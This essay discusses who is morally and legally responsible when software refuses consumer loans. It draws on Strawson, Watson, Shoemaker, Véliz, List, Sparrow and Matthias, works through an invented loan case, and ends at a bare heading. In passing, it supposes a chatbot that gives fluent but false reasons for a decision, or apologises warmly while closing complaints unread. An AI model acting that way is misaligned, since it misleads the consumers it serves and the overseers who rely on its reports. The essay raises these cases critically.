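# Who answers for automated decisions about consumers: moral responsibility, human review and the named contact

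## What it means to be answerable for a decision

Banks, lenders, insurers and large retailers leave many decisions about their customers to software, including who gets a loan, whose account to freeze and which complaints to close. An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes with no human involved, or with a human involved in name only. When such a decision is wrong, somebody has to explain it and put it right, and perhaps somebody deserves blame. Philosophers, lawyers and regulators disagree about whether that should be the institution or particular people inside it, and a few have asked whether it could be the software itself. They also disagree about what a consumer gains from having a human involved.

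The word "responsibility" has several everyday senses. It can mean a duty, as when a lender has a responsibility to keep accurate files, or a cause, as when a frost is responsible for a burst pipe. A person is morally responsible for an act when her relation to it makes praise, blame or a demand for her reasons fitting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes this sense from both duty and cause, and notes that a young child can cause an outcome without being morally responsible for it.

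### A loan refused in error

An invented case serves as the example throughout. A woman applies to a lender for a loan to replace her car. The lender buys her score from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of people's borrowing and sells reports and scores based on them. The bureau's file lists a debt to a furniture shop as unpaid, although she settled it two years ago, and the error puts her score below the lender's cut-off. A clerk at the lender passes the score on, as he does for a few hundred applications a day, and the lender's software rejects her application. When she complains through the website, a chatbot displays the score and the cut-off, offers no way to send in the receipt for the debt, and marks the complaint as closed.

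Under the U.S. Code's *Requirements on users of consumer reports*, part of the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that refuses credit because of a credit bureau's report must notify the applicant, disclose the score it used and name the bureau. It must also tell her that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot give her the specific reasons for it. She can then get a free copy of her report and dispute its accuracy with the bureau. An applicant refused because of an error in her report therefore has to deal with both the bureau that holds the incorrect information and the lender that made the decision.

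In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Trystan Goetze also uses a loan application to explain why the receipt matters. A computer can process only the kinds of input its designers provided for. An applicant meeting a loan officer in person can raise a fact that no form covers, demand the officer's reasons, and go to a supervisor if they are poor. Goetze grants that the officer may be careless or prejudiced, but the applicant still has someone to challenge.

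### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually name two conditions for moral responsibility, each necessary and together sufficient. The control condition requires that the agent acted with enough freedom or control. The knowledge condition, the subject of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), requires that the agent was suitably aware of what she was doing.

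The clerk helped to cause the refusal, yet he seems to fail both conditions. He could not alter the score or the cut-off, and he did not know that the debt was settled. A clerk who had seen the receipt and sent the file through anyway would probably meet both, because he could have held the file back and knew of a good reason to do so.

Knowledge is the harder condition to apply because it covers several things: what the agent is doing, its moral significance, its consequences and, some philosophers add, the alternatives open to her. For a firm that handles cases in bulk, awareness of the consequences matters most. Nobody at the lender foresaw that this woman would lose this loan over a furniture debt, but the manager who bought the scores may well have expected some files to contain errors and some people to lose loans because of them. Michael Zimmerman and Manuel Vargas have held that a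 blameworthy agent must have believed that harm of exactly the kind that occurred could follow. John Fischer and Neal Tognazzini require only that the agent believed somebody would or might come to harm. The manager easily meets this second standard but might not meet the first.

Now suppose the manager did not expect this because she never looked into it. Ignorance normally excuses people, but most philosophers think it does not fully excuse them when it is their own fault. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a man at a fitness centre presses a wall button, thinking it is a light switch. It starts a treadmill on which a woman is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. If he had thrown away the operating booklet unread, he could hardly plead ignorance. Holly Smith calls an earlier lapse of this kind a "benighting act". The manager's benighting act would be signing the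 contract with the bureau without testing a sample of its records.

If blame requires awareness, the manager deserves blame for skipping the test only if she was aware at the time that skipping it was wrong. If she wasn't, we have to look for a still earlier lapse, and we may never find one she knew was wrong. Zimmerman and others accept the consequence that much ordinary blame is misplaced. Their opponents reply that a belief can make someone blameworthy even if she isn't thinking about it at the time. A babysitter who forgets an infant's allergy and feeds it the wrong food seems blameworthy, although the allergy never crossed her mind. A manager whose job includes checking suppliers seems to be in much the same position.

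It is still possible that nobody at either company met both conditions. That would be what Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, and many others call a responsibility gap, a harm for which someone ought to be responsible although nobody qualifies.

### Blame as a relation between persons

The two conditions help to settle when blame is fitting, but they explain little about what blame is. Moritz Schlick argued in 1930 that to ask who is responsible is to ask where a punishment or reward will do some good. By that standard the lender is an obvious target, since a fine might lead it to test its data. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1963) starts from how much people mind about others' attitudes towards them, which Schlick's account leaves out. If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he did it in contempt, but I shall resent only the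 contempt. Strawson argued that in ordinary dealings we demand some goodwill or regard from one another, and that resentment is our response when someone seems to have withheld it.

On this account there are two ways of escaping blame, which Gary Watson later called "excuse" and "exemption". An excuse, such as "she didn't know" or "he was pushed", shows that the act involved no lack of regard, though we may still demand regard from the person in future. An exemption applies when the agent is someone from whom we cannot reasonably demand regard at all, or cannot yet, such as a small child who wipes the bureau's records by banging on a keyboard. We take what Strawson called the objective attitude towards such agents: we manage them, train them or keep out of their way. We may even negotiate with a person we see this way, but we cannot reason with him. The applicant's session with the chatbot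 is rather similar, in that she hunts for wording that will get past it.

Strawson also noticed that some conduct, such as insults and deliberate indifference, injures people mainly through the attitude it shows. This helps to explain why a consumer may have two grievances where the firm sees only one. The applicant was refused a loan, and nobody read the accurate information she sent about herself. Correcting her score would remedy the refusal but might not resolve her complaint that nobody read what she sent.

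Critics have worried that Strawson makes responsibility depend too heavily on whatever practices a community happens to have. His view might imply that if customers grew used to having nobody to blame, nobody would be to blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, R. Jay Wallace replies that the facts about responsibility do depend on our practices, but that those practices include a commitment to fairness, so we can criticise them by their own standard. Zimmerman (2016), in *Moral Responsibility and the Moral Community*, goes further and denies that responsibility is essentially interpersonal in any significant sense. This debate makes little difference for consumer decisions, because a lender and an applicant already have dealings with each other, whatever one thinks about responsibility in general.

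### Attributability, answerability, accountability and liability

In 1996 Watson argued that responsibility has two "faces", attributability and accountability. An act is attributable to an agent when it is her own. Levy summarises this in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy* as the act expressing who she is and where she stands on questions of value. Accountability means being open to sanction, blame or a duty to make amends, and it raises questions of fairness that attributability does not. For example, a man's cruelty may be entirely his own, but full blame could still be unfair if his upbringing was bad enough.

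David Shoemaker then argued for a further kind of responsibility in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011). A person is answerable for an act if others can fairly demand their reasons for it and, if those reasons are inadequate, demand that they revise it. The loan case can be varied so that each of the three kinds of responsibility appears without the others.

- Attributability alone: a manager at the lender reads the applicant's letter and feels nothing, although she believes that it deserves sympathy. The coldness is hers and shows something about her. She has no reasons for it that she could defend, and she has broken no duty by feeling it.
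- Answerability alone: a new head of complaints joins the lender a month after the refusal. The decision was not hers and tells us nothing about her character, and nobody has grounds to punish her. The applicant can still fairly ask her for the reasons and expect her to act if they are bad. (This stretches Shoemaker's sense, in which the reasons are the agent's own. She answers for the lender's reasons because she took a job that consists in doing so.)
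- Accountability alone: everyone in the lending division has agreed to lose part of a bonus when an audit finds serious errors. A man who works only on car leases loses his share. He did nothing and has no reasons to give. He is in the position that Philip Pettit, whom Da Silva quotes, describes as that of the one who "carries the can".

Angela Smith (2012) thinks these distinctions are overdone. In a reply also titled *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, she argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. On her view, we are responsible only for things it makes sense to ask us to justify, so nobody is responsible for her height. The cold manager is responsible for her coldness only if it reflects her judgment about what matters and she can therefore be asked to justify it.

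Smith's best argument uses one of Shoemaker's own examples. George gives his wife Martha carnations every anniversary, although she dislikes them and has dropped hints. Shoemaker takes her quiet disappointment to show that she holds George answerable but not accountable. In another version, she holds him accountable when she discovers that he has had several affairs and swings a golf club at him. Smith asks us to imagine that Martha finally loses her temper over the carnations. Nothing about George has changed, so it would be strange if he had acquired a new kind of responsibility. He was answerable all along, and the cases differ in how serious his failing is and how Martha reacts.

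That seems right about George, but it does less to show that the things a consumer might ask for are the same. Smith allows that the fitting response varies with the gravity of the wrong, the relationship and the standing of the person who blames. An explanation, a corrected decision and a penalty are still separate, and a firm can provide one and refuse the others.

Liability is a legal duty to pay or to put something right, and Smith also treats legal responsibility as a separate conception with its own conditions. It can exist without moral fault. Goetze notes that makers of hazardous materials can be liable for the harm their products do even if they did nothing wrong, and that Helen Nissenbaum proposed the same rule for software developers in the 1990s. Under such a rule, the bureau would owe the applicant compensation however careful its staff had been. Moral responsibility can also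 exist without liability. The U.S. Code excuses a lender that breaks the notice rules if it can show that it maintained reasonable procedures to comply with them. If an employee of such a lender mislaid the applicant's notice out of indifference, the lender might owe the applicant nothing in law, but she would still have good reason to resent what the employee did.

### To whom, and for what

*Holding others responsible* quotes Watson's remark that responsibility is "a triadic relationship", in which somebody is responsible to others for something. In *Responsibility and Reciprocity*, the legal philosopher R. A. Duff (2018) adds a further term. He holds that a person is responsible for something, to someone with the standing to call them to account, under the norms of a particular practice. Someone who fails to turn up for a drink with a friend owes the friend an explanation, but can tell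 a stranger who demands one to mind her own business.

The loan case involves several such relations. The clerk answers to his supervisor for passing scores on promptly. The bureau answers to the applicant for the accuracy of her file, and the lender answers to her for the refusal. The lender also answers to its regulator for its lending as a whole. It might fully satisfy the regulator, with good figures and tidy procedures, without telling the applicant anything.

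On Duff's account, whoever calls someone to answer must also attend seriously to the reply and be ready to answer in turn. If the lender replies that the applicant's income is too low for the loan even with the debt removed, she has to consider that reply on its merits. The lender, in turn, must listen when it asks her to account for an unpaid debt, but it gave her no way to show the receipt. In *The Reciprocity of Criminal Responsibility*, Duff (2024) describes a criminal trial as a process in which the defendant answers a charge and becomes liable to conviction only if he can offer no exculpatory answer, whereas the lender refused the applicant without hearing her answer.

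### Five places for a human

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) complain in *Humans in the Loop* that policymakers who call for a human in automated decisions rarely specify what the human is for, and that without this nobody can tell whether adding one has worked. They list nine possible purposes: correcting errors, taking over in an emergency, giving reasons, protecting the dignity of the people affected, taking the liability or censure, serving as proof that something has been done, slowing the process down, preserving a job for a person, and connecting the system with its users. For a consumer, it is more useful to sort these humans by position than by purpose, because position determines whom she can reach and what that person can do. The table describes five positions, each with a version of the loan case in which the applicant has the human in that position and as few of the others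 as possible.

| Position | What the person does | The applicant's situation |
|---|---|---|
| Decider | Reaches the decision | A loan officer reads the file, sees an unpaid debt and refuses the loan. The letter is unsigned, and complaints go to the chatbot. |
| Reviewer | Reconsiders an automated decision afterwards, with power to change it | An employee she never hears from reopens the file, finds the score below the cut-off and upholds the refusal. |
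| Contact | Can be reached by the consumer, with or without power to change anything | A call-centre agent listens, apologises and reads out the score. |
| Named contact | Is assigned to the case, alone or in a small team, and stays with it | Daniel in customer care knows about the receipt and writes every Friday. He has no access to lending decisions. |
| Accountable executive | Answers personally for an area of business, under outside rules or the firm's own | The regulator knows who runs consumer lending. The applicant does not. |

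A named contact is always a contact, but otherwise holding one position does not imply holding another, though one person can hold several. The manager of a small-town bank might once have held all five, which may be why people who ask for "a human" seldom say which position they mean.

In the original case, the applicant has no decider, reviewer or contact, and if the lender has an accountable executive, she has never heard of them. Yet the lender could truthfully say that a human handled her application. The clerk is a human in the loop, meaning a person who takes part in individual decisions before they take effect. But he had only a few seconds and a number, so his part was not meaningful human involvement, which requires the information, competence, time and authority to alter the outcome.

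Her loan depends on a receipt that Daniel could take from her but not act on. The unseen reviewer who could have acted on it never knew it existed.

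## Whether an AI system can bear moral responsibility

The applicant in the loan case got through to nobody but a chatbot. If software could be morally responsible for refusing her, she would have had something to blame all along. Many philosophers deny that it could, and most of their arguments have the same form:

1. An agent is morally responsible for a decision only if it has certain capacities, such as the ability to respond to moral reasons.
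2. No current AI system has all of these capacities.
3. Therefore, no current AI system is morally responsible for a decision.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to show either that some system has all the capacities or that the ones it lacks are unnecessary for responsibility. Firoozbakht and Shahraeini (2026) defend a recent version of the argument in *The Possibility of Moral Responsibility in Artificial Intelligence*. They hold that current systems lack moral understanding, intentionality and accountability, and that calling a system responsible risks obscuring the accountability of people and institutions. Much of the earlier literature was written when software could do far less, and some of its examples no longer fit current systems.

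The chatbot in the loan case would be too easy a test of whether an AI system can bear moral responsibility, because it could only display a score and a cut-off. By late 2026 a lender can install a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce its own, and give it access to files and permission to change decisions. Suppose the applicant sends her receipt to such a system, referred to here as the assistant. The assistant replies that the furniture debt brought her score below the cut-off, that the receipt proves she settled the debt, and that the refusal was a mistake. It then approves the loan.

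### Responding to moral reasons

An agent responds to moral reasons if it can recognise that something counts morally for or against an act, and can act accordingly. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, treats this ability as necessary for moral agency and denies that algorithms have it. In her view, people can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons. She describes software that finds customers for expensive, low-quality American colleges by picking out people in the poorest postcodes who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. The software cannot consider whether preying on them is wrong, or give up the work for something more ethical.

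The assistant is harder to rule out as a bearer of moral responsibility, because it changed its decision when the applicant gave it a reason, without anyone reprogramming it. That alone proves little, since it might approve a loan for anyone who uploads a document or complains three times. A tester could send it forged receipts, receipts for the wrong debt, and angry messages with no receipt. If only genuine receipts for the right debt changed the outcome, the assistant would be responding to evidence about debts.

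To find out whether a system responds to moral reasons, the tester would need cases in which fairness and the lender's rules conflict. Suppose a rule closes every complaint after thirty days. One applicant missed the deadline because she was in hospital, and another because he forgot. A system that reopened her complaint, left his closed and gave the hospital stay as its reason would be behaving much like a conscientious loan officer.

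Véliz replies that a robot may offer to carry a woman's heavy shopping, but the strain on her arms is only an instruction to the robot, because nothing matters to it. Véliz adds that an algorithm cannot assess the goal it serves. Commercial language models now refuse some instructions, and will criticise a lending policy if asked, although their developers trained them to do both. So the objection now has to rest on something missing behind the behaviour, rather than on what such systems visibly fail to do.

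### Moral understanding

AI systems might lack the understanding that moral responsibility requires. Véliz argues that nobody can understand what it means to inflict pain without having felt pain. If a woman asks a creature that has never felt pain to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts, and the creature moves, Véliz doubts that it has responded to her reason. She also argues that rules are only stand-ins for moral reasons. A programmer who told software never to make anyone cry would have to add an exception for vaccinating children, and then another for each case nobody had thought of.

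The point about rules applies mainly to hand-written software. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) describes the alternative of training a system on many examples of good moral decisions and letting it extrapolate. He thinks this may come closer to human judgement but makes the system's reliability harder to verify in advance. Language models get most of their behaviour from training, so the lender has no list of the assistant's rules to inspect, and the assistant could handle hospital stays sensibly but bereavements oddly.

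In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) argues that an agent could have moral understanding without feeling anything. On Semler's account, having a concept roughly means being able to use it accurately and appropriately, though the standard may be demanding. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary, and someone with moral concepts should be able to tell a moral norm from a convention. We could test the assistant for this last ability by asking whether refusing a loan over a settled debt would still be wrong if the lender's handbook allowed it, and then asking the same about filing a complaint on the wrong form.

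It would probably get both questions right. Semler does not claim that existing systems have moral concepts, and two correct answers would not show that they do, because a system could be imitating the many texts about rules and morality. Correct answers to a long series of unfamiliar cases would be better evidence, though in Véliz's view no number of cases would be enough.

### Intentions of its own

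Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, sets out five conditions for treating behaviour as an action open to moral judgement:

- The agent has internal mental states, including beliefs, desires and an "intending to act".
- It does something outwardly.
- The internal states cause what it does.
- The behaviour has an effect in the world.
- The effect falls on someone whom it can harm or help.

Johnson thinks computers can meet all of these conditions except the one about mental states. The lender's software had internal states that caused it to change the status of an application, and a woman lost a loan as a result. But the software had no intention to act, which Johnson holds can come only from an agent's freedom. She imagines two men, John and Jack, with identical beliefs and desires about a woman called Mary. John forms the intention to shoot her and pulls the trigger, but Jack does not.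 Johnson attributes this difference to their freedom.

This argument relies heavily on human freedom, which Johnson admits is mysterious. Some computer systems are unpredictable even to their programmers, and a defender of machine agency might say that these systems are free in the same sense as people. She answers that we cannot know whether their indeterminacy resembles ours in the way that matters morally. That is a reason to suspend judgement, yet she concludes that computers can never be moral agents on their own. Philosophers who think that freedom is compatible with determinism will also object to the example, because they don't think freedom requires a choice that beliefs and desires leave open.

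Some accounts of intention are less demanding. On one that Semler discusses, intending something largely means having a plan and reasoning about how to carry it out. List counts something as an intentional agent if it has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. The assistant arguably meets this standard when it reopens the file, compares the receipt with the bureau's entry and recalculates the score to correct the decision.

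Even so, an AI system's aim might not be its own. Courtenage (2024), in *Intelligent Machines, Collectives, and Moral Responsibility*, argues that artificial entities may choose their actions and still be excused, because of where the beliefs and desires behind those choices come from. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* contains a related argument that engineered products cannot have the kind of autonomy that responsibility requires. One reply is that people don't choose their first values either, and parents work hard to instil them.

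The lender, though, can keep shaping the assistant for as long as it uses it. If the lender adds an instruction tonight to uphold every refusal under five thousand dollars, the assistant will probably comply tomorrow. A loan officer given that order could protest, leak it or resign. A system's decisions are hardly attributable to it in Watson's sense unless it can hold to a view about fairness when its operator instructs otherwise, and a lender has little reason to want a system that can do so.

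### Sentience

Véliz's main argument is that a moral agent must be sentient, meaning able to feel pleasure and pain. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but feels nothing. A moral zombie would give to charity and insult people, but without compassion or guilt. Véliz argues that it could not be a moral agent because valuing something involves feeling. To a being that feels nothing, values would be items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights. She offers psychopaths as evidence that intelligence is not enough. They can be very clever and can discuss moral arguments, but she thinks their lack of remorse and sympathy leaves them unable to appreciate morality.

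The assistant gives us no good evidence that it feels anything. It may write "I'm sorry for the distress this caused", but a program that learned from human text could write that whether or not it felt sorry. Véliz admits that she cannot prove that software isn't sentient, just as she cannot prove that rocks aren't, but she puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks software is sentient.

Whether sentience is necessary is much less clear, because neither Véliz nor Semler has a decisive example. Semler replies to Véliz that beliefs, desires and intentions can function without any accompanying feeling. A teacher can want a marker to write on the whiteboard without feeling a longing for it, and Semler doubts that even her underlying wish to share what she knows has to feel like anything. Véliz could answer that the teacher cares about sharing what she knows and must feel this caring at some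 point, even if she doesn't feel it now.

Requiring sentience is also awkward because a company has no feelings of its own. The lender would therefore not be morally responsible either, unless the feelings of its staff somehow met the requirement.

### Being a fit target of sanction

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, also links moral responsibility to suffering, but for a different reason. He asks whether we could try an autonomous weapon for a war crime. To hold someone responsible, he argues, is to regard them as a proper target of blame or praise, and so of punishment or reward. We must therefore be able to at least imagine punishing them. We could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but he thinks none of this would be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that moved us. If it turned out to be innocent, we would have to feel that we had wronged it and owed it something.

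Nothing the lender can do to the assistant fits that description. The lender can retrain it, restrict its permissions or switch it off, and nobody would owe the assistant an apology if the fault turned out to be the bureau's. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) also treats the ability to be affected by other people's reactions as necessary but not sufficient for responsibility. Dogs feel pain and pleasure, but we don't hold a dog responsible for tipping over a vase with its tail. In the chapter's thought experiment, a scientist replaces a person's nerve cells with microchips, step by step, while everything else goes on as before. The experiment is meant to discourage readers from dismissing machine pain as nonsense, but it does not show that any machine feels pain now.

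Sparrow's inference from blame to punishment is open to doubt. If the manager who signed the contract with the bureau had died before anyone noticed the errors, nobody could have punished her, but she might still have been to blame. Sparrow could reply that she was the kind of being that can be punished. That reply does not work for companies, which courts fine even though companies cannot suffer. By contrast, Schlick's idea that we should direct punishment or reward where it will do some good might already apply to the assistant, since retraining it could prevent the next wrongful refusal. But this would not show that the assistant deserved to be punished, since repairing a faulty boiler also does good.

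The numbered argument still looks sound for current systems. The assistant responds fairly well to reasons and may handle moral concepts well, but its aims are largely the lender's. That is enough to exclude it from moral responsibility even if sentience isn't required.

### Accountable without being responsible

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, try to avoid the dispute about minds. They count something as an agent if it responds to stimuli, can change its state without a stimulus, and can change the rules by which its state changes. Whether it qualifies depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer chooses to look at. They judge an agent good if all its actions respect a threshold and evil if any action violates it.

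For lending software, the threshold might be that it never refuses an applicant because of a debt they have already paid. A fixed cut-off would not count as an agent, because it never changes its own rules. The assistant might count as one if it acts without prompting and adjusts how it handles receipts based on earlier cases. If it then refused even one applicant over a paid debt, it would be evil in this technical sense, although nobody would have grounds to resent it.

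On their view, as Véliz reports it, an agent is accountable for some good or evil if it is the source, and responsible only if it also had the right intentional states. "Accountable" is therefore weaker here than it was for Watson, since it implies no sanction and no duty to make amends. Véliz objects that identifying someone as a moral agent already means treating them as open to praise and blame. The disagreement is partly about words. A lender needs to find out which software produced a run of wrongful refusals and withdraw it, but it can do that without calling the software a moral agent.

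*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* makes a more practical objection, that a program is not a moral agent if it cannot modify the table of rules that controls it. The designer, who sees this table, bears full responsibility for what such a program does, even though it may seem to its users to act by itself. The chatbot that closed the applicant's complaint would be a program of this kind.

### From companies to machines

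List argues that if companies can be morally responsible, machines could be too. He starts from the view that some companies are responsible in their own right. He proposes that an entity is fit to be held responsible if it can judge what is right and wrong and act on those judgements, has reasonable access to the information it needs to make them, and controls which option it takes. A well-organised company can meet these conditions through its procedures, compliance department and ethics committee. List suggests that a company is a kind of artificial intelligence made up of people instead of electronic hardware, and he sees no reason in principle why electronic hardware could not meet the same conditions.

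In his view, a machine can be responsible only if it has the capacities responsibility requires, not merely because somebody has to be responsible. A hurricane does not become responsible for the damage it causes just because hardly any human is to blame.

How well the assistant meets List's conditions depends partly on its settings. If the lender stopped letting it reopen files, the assistant would have no more control over the outcome than Daniel, the named contact who wrote every Friday. Moral judgement is the harder condition to meet. List borrows Philip Pettit's word "conversable" for an agent whom we can challenge with moral reasons and who can offer justifications in return. In 2021 List did not claim that any truly conversable AI system existed, but the assistant can at least respond to such challenges and offer justifications.

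A critic might say that companies are conversable only because their staff are, and that a machine has no staff to rely on. List replies that different mechanisms can produce the same capacity. That is plausible, but it leaves open whether the mechanism inside a language model can produce it. The critic gets some support from an argument in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* that an organisation of people and AI systems is culpable for an action only if people play an appropriate role in bringing it about. On that view, the more a lender leaves to its AI assistant, the weaker the grounds for blaming even the lender.

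List proposes that regulators should permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are fit to be held responsible or their legal representatives take full responsibility. *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, a reply to List, rejects the proposal. It argues that requiring "moral" AI would be too onerous, because such AI is so difficult to build and there are other ways to check a system's quality. It also argues that transferring liability can fill a gap only by applying norms about group responsibility that we have independent reasons to accept. This second point seems right in the loan case. If the lender ought to compensate the applicant, it is because the lender runs the lending business and made the decision for its own purposes, which would be equally true if a loan officer had refused the loan.

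### Personhood as a practical device

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer for practical purposes, and sets aside the question of what an AI system really is. It suggests conferring these rights and responsibilities separately, so that a society could make an AI system open to sanctions and able to enter contracts without giving it a vote or supposing that it is conscious.

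Leibo and colleagues use the arrest of ships as one of their models. A ship can do immense harm while its owner is abroad and hidden behind shell companies, so maritime law allows a claimant to sue the ship itself. If the owner doesn't appear, a court can order the ship sold to pay the claim. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner has died. If it caused harm, a court could seize its funds or "arrest" its software.

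Their own test of usefulness gives little reason to make the lender's assistant a legal person. The applicant knows who the lender is, and the lender has an address, a regulator and money. She could sue the assistant as well, but it would have only the money the lender chose to give it. Legal personhood would help more if an online loan app had cheated someone and nobody could trace the people behind it.

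Even if sanctioning the app were useful, that would not show that the app had wronged anyone in the sense that makes resentment fitting. Leibo and colleagues would reply that there is no further fact to find, since they regard moral personhood too as a status that communities confer. But if usefulness settles the matter, a lender that finds it useful to blame its software has at least some argument that the software is responsible. Strawson's critics had a similar worry about letting a community's practices decide who is responsible.

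### Whether a chatbot's reasons amount to an answer

The assistant seems to have answered the applicant, because it gave her reasons and revised the decision, as we ask of someone who is answerable. Whether it actually did depends partly on where its explanation came from.

Suppose the scoring software refused the loan and the assistant only dealt with the complaint. The assistant can report the decision as a call-centre agent might, by looking up the record and correctly saying that the score fell twenty points short. If the applicant asks why the cut-off was chosen, the true reasons are those of whoever set it. The assistant may produce a fluent paragraph about protecting customers from debts they can't afford, when the manager chose the number to keep down the workload.

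If the assistant itself refused the loan, its explanation would be more text produced by the model, and might not describe what led to the refusal. One way to check is to run the application again with the furniture debt marked as paid. If the system still refuses, the debt did not make the difference, however convincing the explanation was. List mentions a proposal by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka for an "ethical black box", a device like a flight recorder that would log a system's inputs and internal states so that investigators could reconstruct a decision. The log would be more useful to a regulator than to the applicant, who wouldn't be able to read it.

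Loan officers also give reasons other than the ones that led to their decisions, sometimes without knowing it. But an officer can vouch for the reason she gives. If it proves false, the applicant can accuse her of lying or carelessness, and her manager can hold it against her. When the assistant gives a false reason, people report it as a software bug.

An answer to a complaint usually also includes a promise. If the assistant writes that the money will arrive by Friday, whether this commits anyone depends on what the lender has authorised the assistant to do. If it has the right permissions, the message is the lender's promise, made through software. List reports a reviewer's suggestion that an AI system could be a "conduit" for the legal responsibility of the firm that uses it, even if the system is not a moral agent. That describes the assistant well, because it can commit the lender but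 has no standing to make promises on its own behalf.

The assistant also has no money of its own with which to make amends. The applicant had to rent a car for two weeks while she waited, and the assistant can credit her account with the cost, but the money is the lender's. In 2017 a European Parliament report recommended exploring a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would make them responsible for making good any damage they cause. List suggests that an AI system's responsibility might have to be backed by assets or insurance. Either arrangement could compensate the applicant, but only if someone else had funded it first.

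An apology is more difficult. She complained that nobody had read what she sent, and now a program has processed the receipt and acted on it. This is an improvement, but regard in Strawson's sense is an attitude, and we have no good reason to think the assistant has that attitude towards her. Leibo and colleagues warn that designers can exploit people's readiness to treat software as a person. A chatbot that apologised warmly while closing complaints unread would be an example.

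So the applicant has received a good answer, but the lender gave it. If the answer had been bad, her complaint would also have been against the lender.

### If a future system did qualify

Suppose a later system met List's conditions, had feelings, and could refuse the lender's instructions because they were unfair. The applicant could then resent the system if it ignored her receipt, and an apology from it might be worth having. But she would also owe it a serious hearing, as Duff requires of anyone who calls another to answer.

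The lender's position would change more. Sparrow points out that robots capable of being punished would be full moral persons, so an army that built them to spare its soldiers would be sending new soldiers in their place. Similarly, a lender that automated its complaints department to save on staff would have taken on new staff.

Véliz fears that if people blame algorithms, those who design, commission and supervise them will escape notice. This prediction is reasonable, and firms would have an incentive to encourage such blame, but it does not show that those people would be less responsible. Blaming one party does not require blaming another less. If the manager neglected to test the bureau's records, nothing the system did later changes that. List holds people responsible for what an AI system does to the extent that they knowingly operated it, authorised its use or designed it, and they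 still have these roles when the system is responsible too.

One of List's own comparisons suggests some reduction in human responsibility. Parents help to make their children who they are, but we don't normally hold them responsible for what their adult children do. By analogy, if a mature system read the receipt, understood it and refused the loan out of spite, its designers might have less to answer for than if they had left a bug in the code. The lender, though, is more like an employer than a parent, because it chose the system, put it to work for profit and could have overruled it. Johnson describes designer, artefact and user as acting together, and says that people who release a program without knowing quite what it will do are taking a risk. That would be no less true if the program had a mind of its own.

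The applicant might also have trouble finding the system she wanted to blame. Leibo and colleagues say that anything with obligations needs a stable address, so that others can identify it and hold it to those obligations. A lender may run many copies of one model and replace them all within months. If the system that refused her in March were gone by June, its successor would have her file but would not have made the decision, and she would still need the lender to pay for the rented car.

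## Whether automation leaves harms that nobody is responsible for

If the lender's software isn't responsible for refusing the applicant, we would expect some person or company to be. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that with some machines nobody is. Matthias, a programmer who became a philosopher, had in mind machines that go on learning while people use them. The argument has six steps:

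1. We can justly hold someone responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among suitable alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has this control. The operator has it as long as the machine works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible for faults.
3. A machine that learns in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control everything it does.
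4. Therefore we cannot justly hold either of them responsible for the things they could not predict or control.
5. We are not going to give up such machines.
6. Therefore they will cause harms for which nobody is responsible.

A candle illustrates the second step. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. For the third step, Matthias describes lifts that learn from the traffic in an office tower and leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, which makes the executive miss a meeting, at great cost. The manufacturer could not have foreseen the delay, because the lifts had changed their own settings to suit the building. Some errors are a normal part of how the lifts work, because they learn by trial and error.

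The loan case does not fit this argument because the lender's cut-off never changes and the mistake was in the bureau's file, where a check could have found it. Suppose instead that the lender uses a scoring program that adjusts itself after every missed payment. In March a furniture factory closes, and many of its workers, who had bought furniture on credit from the factory shop, fall behind on their loans. The program starts to count any furniture credit against an applicant, a rule that nobody at the lender chose or knew about. In April it refuses the woman, although her file now correctly lists her debt as paid.

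Although nobody could have predicted that the program would refuse this woman in April, the manager who bought it could predict that it would pick up some bad rules and refuse some good applicants. Matthias argues in a footnote that this kind of prediction does not help to settle who is responsible, because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best is no guarantee against errors. This seems too quick, because on Fischer and Tognazzini's account of foresight, it is enough to believe that somebody might come to harm. Matthias also concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. Matthias calls this a different point, but it is the main one for a lender, because the lender decides whether to use the program at all.

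The fifth step is also weaker for loans than for lifts. Matthias thinks that we need learning machines for tasks too complex for simple, verifiable programs, and that human supervision is sometimes impossible, either in principle or for economic reasons. A lift has to respond within seconds, but a lender can take hours to decide on a loan. The lender could let its program learn overnight, test the new version on old applications, and use it only once somebody had approved the results. If it skips this to save money, it has chosen to do without control. Matthias later stressed the power of companies too, telling The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling firms such as Google and Apple.

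### Eliminating the candidates

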